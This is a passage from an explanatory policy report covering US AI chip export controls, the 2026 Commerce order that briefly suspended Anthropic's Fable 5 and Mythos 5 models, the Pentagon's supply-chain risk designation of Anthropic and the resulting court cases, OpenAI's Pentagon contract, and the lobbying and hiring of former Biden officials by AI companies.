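- **AI chips:** keep the ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, and don't allow sales of slightly weaker ones such as the H200, from the generation before.
- **Chipmaking machines:** get allies to match American restrictions, including on parts and repairs. He thought this the most durable form of control, because chips can be smuggled or stockpiled while a full set of machines is very hard to replace.
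- **Remote access:** stop Chinese companies from renting compute abroad or using American frontier models through subsidiaries.
- **Trusted AI:** agree on voluntary standards with allies, starting with testing before release and published safety reports. He expected this to favour American models, because the leading Chinese developers publish little about such tests.

He testified that the Biden administration, his former employer, "did not take action that was decisive or rapid enough" to extend the American lead, and that its agreements with allies came too late to stop China from stockpiling equipment. He had led this policy himself, but he presented the criticism as Anthropic's view ("we believe") and didn't discuss his own part. He had been more direct in the ChinaTalk interview. Asked about the slow pace, he said that whoever had been leading technology policy would "of course" say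 that the government could have done more, faster, and he described a constant contest with industry interests.

The criticism matched what he had wanted in government, and it was also useful to Anthropic. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had attacked the company in October over its views on regulation, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* gave the most prominence to the "Biden shortcomings".

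### The H200 decision and the bills in Congress

Trump rejected the advice on chips within a week. On 8 December he announced on social media that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China and that the US government would receive 25% of the money. Blackwell chips remained off limits. Amodei responded at Davos in January 2026 by comparing such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, which was much stronger language than Chhabra had used before the Senate.

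A drafting accident then opened a wider gap in the controls. Since 2023 they had covered Chinese-owned companies wherever they operated. The diffusion rule required licences worldwide, so it deleted that provision as redundant. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it didn't restore the old provision. McGuire told Schneider that some companies concluded they could legally ship even Blackwell chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS ruled this out in emergency guidance at the end of May 2026. Nobody had needed a licence, so the government had no record of how many chips companies had shipped. McGuire opposes chip sales to China, but he thought the administration had never intended to allow these.

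Congress has moved closer to Chhabra's position than the White House has. By mid-June 2026, the Republican-controlled House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved 18 export control bills in a couple of months. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell or better chips to China for several years. The MATCH Act would push allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking machines, much as Chhabra had recommended, and the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control the use of American technology over the internet. These bills were not yet law. McGuire expected some of them to go into the annual defence bill at the end of the year, but he couldn't tell whether the important ones would.

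### The evidence so far

The evidence on hardware favours Chhabra, though he supplied much of it himself. In his testimony, he quoted Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 that China was short of "key core technologies" and had to "face up to the gap" in AI. He also noted that China spent more than $400 billion on imported semiconductors in 2024, more than on oil or any other imported good. That figure covers every kind of chip, and it doesn't settle the dispute with Nvidia, because a country that buys so many foreign chips is both short of hardware and still dependent on its suppliers.

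The gap between the two countries' models is harder to measure. In his June 2026 interview with Schneider, McGuire guessed roughly that open models, the downloadable kind DeepSeek publishes, were about a year behind the best American one. Chhabra told the Senate that Chinese companies make up for their lack of compute partly through distillation, and McGuire said they also use American models to speed up their own research. If China keeps up this way, limits on access to models may now matter more than limits on chips.

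Opponents of the controls could cite DeepSeek's success in early 2025 as evidence that the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had built a strong model despite them. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that Amodei drew the opposite lesson. In Amodei's view, DeepSeek's engineers were so good that they lacked only the hardware, so the United States should keep or tighten the controls. DeepSeek's results alone can't show which reading is right, because nobody knows what the company would have built with all the chips it wanted.

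Smuggling makes the effect of the controls harder to judge. McGuire said that smugglers were getting large numbers of AI chips into China through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and that China had also used front companies to have chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. If he is right, some of China's progress came from foreign hardware that the controls were meant to block, and the effect of well-enforced controls is still unknown.

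### The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic itself. Three days earlier, the company had released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for named items without publishing a general rule. Fortune (2026) called it the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

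The government feared that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy had brought his researchers' findings to officials, and Trump personally approved the order, according to Quartz. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a source who said that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos, and this may have been another reason for the order. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised the suspicion in their talks.

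The letter barred access by any foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent and fair process. Sacks blamed Amodei, who he said had been told of the problem and refused to fix it.

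The order went much further than the controls Chhabra had asked for, which were meant to keep Chinese companies away from American models. It covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. Its legal basis was also new. BIS had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Even the diffusion rule had covered only model weights. One customer, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. McGuire pointed out that the government was barring Canadians from the models while leaving gaps through which China could get the chips that run them.

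Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, joined the talks the next day. She and Tom Brown, a co-founder in charge of the company's computing, spoke by phone with Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Anthropic also sent three senior technical staff to Washington to meet government security researchers.

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June, letting a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew it on 30 June after BIS reassessed the risks, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick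 reports of serious security problems, and staff and compute for joint research.

Heck's proposals in the talks aren't publicly known. In September, when Lutnick said Anthropic was "back on the right side", Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) credited Brown with much of the repair, as he had kept talking to both officials.

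## Military use, AI regulation and the dispute over Biden-era hires, 2025 and 2026

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company was already in court against the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allowed. Anthropic refused to permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal weapons that work without human control.

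### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's version of Claude had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. Officials could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but the terms had always ruled out the two disputed uses.

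In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended these in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He said that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, where mistakes could be so grave. Better models might therefore remove the objection to weapons, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

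On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all AI contracts. He met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. Heck later described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

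On 26 February, Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted, though he accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). Anthropic later said its exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas", not operational decisions.

### The designation and the two court rulings

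On 27 February President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation, which restricts the use of a company's products in defence work, and barred defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military. He made a formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

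The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and broken the first of the two laws. The government's entire justification was in a four-page memorandum, which relied on the claim that Anthropic kept a back door into models it had delivered. The government's lawyers later backed away from that claim. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that the wider penalties were "illegal and baseless".

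The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it had refused to suspend the designation during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covered.

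Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its own product and found none. The appeals court's majority needed only a reason to doubt that Claude would be available when the military wanted it. By that standard, a supplier can become a "risk" by openly refusing a particular use. Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argued that a company doing critical work for the military creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it does little to justify Hegseth's order to contractors.

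On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request, Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

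Lin's ruling was still in effect after the appeals court's decision. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems under the 2018 law, but it cannot enforce the general ban on doing business with Anthropic. A rehearing may come too late to save Anthropic's military work. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by 11 September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to finish by October.

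### What OpenAI agreed to

In early February 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, and it accepted the "all lawful uses" condition that Anthropic was resisting. OpenAI had dropped its ban on military work two years earlier. Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the company had spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deal.

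On 27 February, hours after Trump's order against Anthropic, Sam Altman announced a second agreement, covering classified systems. Neither side has published the full contract, but OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives extracts. The company listed three "red lines", under which the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

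The contract language is looser than the red lines. It permits use for "all lawful purposes" and forbids the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban such weapons. Anthropic wanted a limit that applied regardless of Pentagon policy.

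On surveillance, the first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After heavy criticism, the two sides added a clause on 2 March saying that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. A second clause extends this to deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and other Pentagon intelligence agencies could not use its services without a new agreement. The amended text comes close to Anthropic's limit on surveillance, but how much it prohibits depends heavily on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", because intelligence agencies have long argued that Americans' data gathered while spying on foreigners is incidental.

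OpenAI said the contract held the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so that later changes couldn't weaken the limits. In the published extracts, only the weapons directive has a date that would fix it to one version.

OpenAI's better argument was about technical control. It would run the models in the cloud, keep its own safety filters in place and have engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. It said this gave its agreement more guardrails than Anthropic's. The court record partly supports the comparison. Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how officials used Claude. But cloud-only use mainly keeps a model from running aboard a drone or missile, and would not by itself stop someone from using the model to choose targets for a weapon elsewhere.

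### How Mulligan and Baker defended the agreement

Katrina Mulligan and Sasha Baker spoke at a staff meeting on 27 February, shortly before Altman announced the deal. One of them said that Anthropic's relationship with the government had broken down because Amodei had offended Pentagon leaders, partly with blog posts that "the department got upset about". *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports the remark but does not identify which of them made it. The remark fits Judge Lin's later finding of retaliation better than it fits the Pentagon's account. A senior official told Axios, "This was never personal for us" (*OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks*, 2026).

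Mulligan made much of the public case for the Pentagon deal, mostly on X that weekend. She wrote that American law "already constrains the worst outcomes" and that technical controls were "often more reliable than contract clauses", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Leadership Defends Deal With Pentagon as Employees Wait in Limbo* reported. On LinkedIn she argued that cloud-only access would keep the models from being built directly into weapons or sensors. She also said that a contract with the NSA or domestic police would have needed different terms, but that no law allowed the Pentagon to conduct domestic surveillance.

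She was wrong on an important detail. Asked whether the Pentagon could buy and analyse commercial data on a large scale, she replied that it had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) pointed to a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes such purchases. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had also bought Americans' location data without warrants. The 2 March amendment explicitly mentions purchased data, which would have been unnecessary if the Pentagon could not use it.

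Mulligan at first promised a fuller explanation of the contract, but on 3 March she told a critic that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language". She said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place", but did not say what those were. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that only publishing the contract could settle the matter. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract excluded the NSA. Neither was neutral, since Rozenshtein later filed a brief on Anthropic's side and Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Their complaint is still valid, because outsiders can't check OpenAI's description against the full text.

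Baker said less in public about the contract itself. At a conference in April, she said the armed forces and intelligence agencies would have to train a generation of staff to keep applying "appropriate human judgment", Nextgov reported. She warned that no large language model was foolproof, and said AI might end up "revolutionizing the targeting cycle", the process of finding and striking targets. She attributed the phrase about judgement to the Pentagon, and it closely follows the weapons directive. It is a weaker standard than OpenAI's red line, which bars the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Sarah Shoker, a former geopolitics researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the defence industry has not agreed on what adequate human supervision means.

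Altman took responsibility for the deal, admitted that it had been "rushed", and suggested that Anthropic had wanted more operational control than OpenAI did. Before the announcement, 96 OpenAI employees had signed a letter urging the company to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. OpenAI opposed the supply-chain designation and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle with Anthropic. Some OpenAI employees joined Google employees in a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

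### State laws and a national standard

The companies also differed over who should regulate AI. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in Trump's main budget bill. Anthropic opposed the moratorium because it would have blocked state laws without setting any federal rules, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) said he still preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

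Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures for frontier models. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

OpenAI put more weight on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In its March 2025 submission on Trump's AI Action Plan, it asked the federal government to relieve developers of burdensome state rules in return for voluntary cooperation. That August, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, urged Governor Newsom to treat companies as meeting California's requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A year later, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), a newsletter from the Revolving Door Project, a left-leaning watchdog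 group, described OpenAI as still "aggressively pushing" for preemption.

Both companies say they want national rules, so they disagree mostly about what should happen until those exist. Anthropic wants states to keep their powers in the meantime. OpenAI's approach would let companies replace state requirements with promises to a federal agency, which are easier to change than a law.

Amodei and Lehane made these arguments themselves. Among the former NSC staff, Tarun Chhabra came closest to the subject when he proposed safety standards to the Senate, but those were voluntary and meant for the United States and its allies. Baker described her work with policymakers as bringing OpenAI's engineers to Congress, the White House and the Pentagon to explain the technology. She worried that the government would "try a bunch of wrong things" before finding the right approach.

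Anthropic reported spending $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, against $2.22 million for OpenAI, according to the Revolving Door Project. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) noted that this was already more than the $3.1 million Anthropic spent in all of 2025. Its lobbyists worked on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards and Pentagon procurement. OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the second quarter, its highest quarterly total up to then, on subjects including copyright, cloud computing and privacy. Meta spent $5.99 million in the same quarter.

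Anthropic also paid outside lobbying firms $1.54 million in the first half of the year, and OpenAI paid them $660,000. Companies normally include such payments in their own totals, so adding them to those totals would probably count some of the money twice. None of these figures includes election spending. OpenAI executives helped found and fund Leading the Future, a political group that backs candidates in both parties who are friendly to the AI industry, while Anthropic helps fund Carson's group, which favours safety regulation.

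### The criticism from the right

In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping public rules to serve a private interest, in this case by burdening start-ups with costs that a large company can easily afford. Sacks and other critics on the right treated Anthropic's hires from the Biden administration as evidence of such a strategy.

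Amodei replied on 21 October without naming Sacks. He wrote that every major AI company had hired policy experts from both parties, that Anthropic chose people for "expertise, integrity, and competence", and that its advisory council included former senior Trump officials. He also listed areas of agreement with the administration, including energy supply and the AI Action Plan. He argued that it made no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

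Amodei's best evidence is the revenue exemption in SB 53, since a company trying to slow down small competitors would be unlikely to ask the state to exempt them. The exemption is less help to a competitor with more than $500 million in revenue. The hires are weak evidence of a plan. Anthropic had argued for tight chip controls before Chhabra arrived, and a company that already wanted such rules had good reason to employ the people who had written them. But Amodei did not say how many Republicans and Democrats the company had hired, so his claim of balance is hard to check.

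Chris Liddell, a prominent Republican who was a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. His appointment did little to protect the company, which Trump denounced about two weeks later. Dean Ball, OpenAI's best-known recruit from the Trump administration, had sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon and signed briefs filed in March and April 2026.

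### The criticism from the left

The Revolving Door Project objects to both companies' hires. In August 2026 it counted 22 former senior Biden officials at OpenAI, more than at any other AI company, and 14 at Anthropic. It argues that these hires help the industry win contracts and lighter regulation, and it wants the next Democratic administration to keep them out of senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement. Critics on the right concentrated on Anthropic, although by this count OpenAI had hired more of Biden's senior officials.

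The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 people across the industry on 3 August. The project's researchers searched for former executive branch staff who now worked for AI companies or sat on their boards. They judged seniority by job titles and the scope of the work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. They defined the industry broadly to include chipmakers, consultants, lobbying groups and investors.

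This kind of search can miss people, so the totals are best read as minimums. They also don't cover how many Republicans each company hired, what share of its staff the former officials make up, or what anyone did after being hired. Some of the people named in the newsletter do work that could help a company win government business. Joel Meyer, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies, and OpenAI hired two people from the office that handed out federal subsidies for chip factories. This suggests a commercial motive for some of the hiring, but it isn't evidence that any of these people obtained a contract or weakened a rule.

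The newsletter identifies only four of the officials it names at OpenAI and Anthropic as former NSC staff: Baker at OpenAI, and Chhabra, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee at Anthropic. There may be others among the 36. It lists Mulligan only as a former Pentagon official because she served at the NSC under Obama. Three of the six best-known NSC veterans at the two companies, Anna Makanju, Michael Sellitto and Heck, left the NSC staff before Biden became president, so a count of Biden officials omits them.
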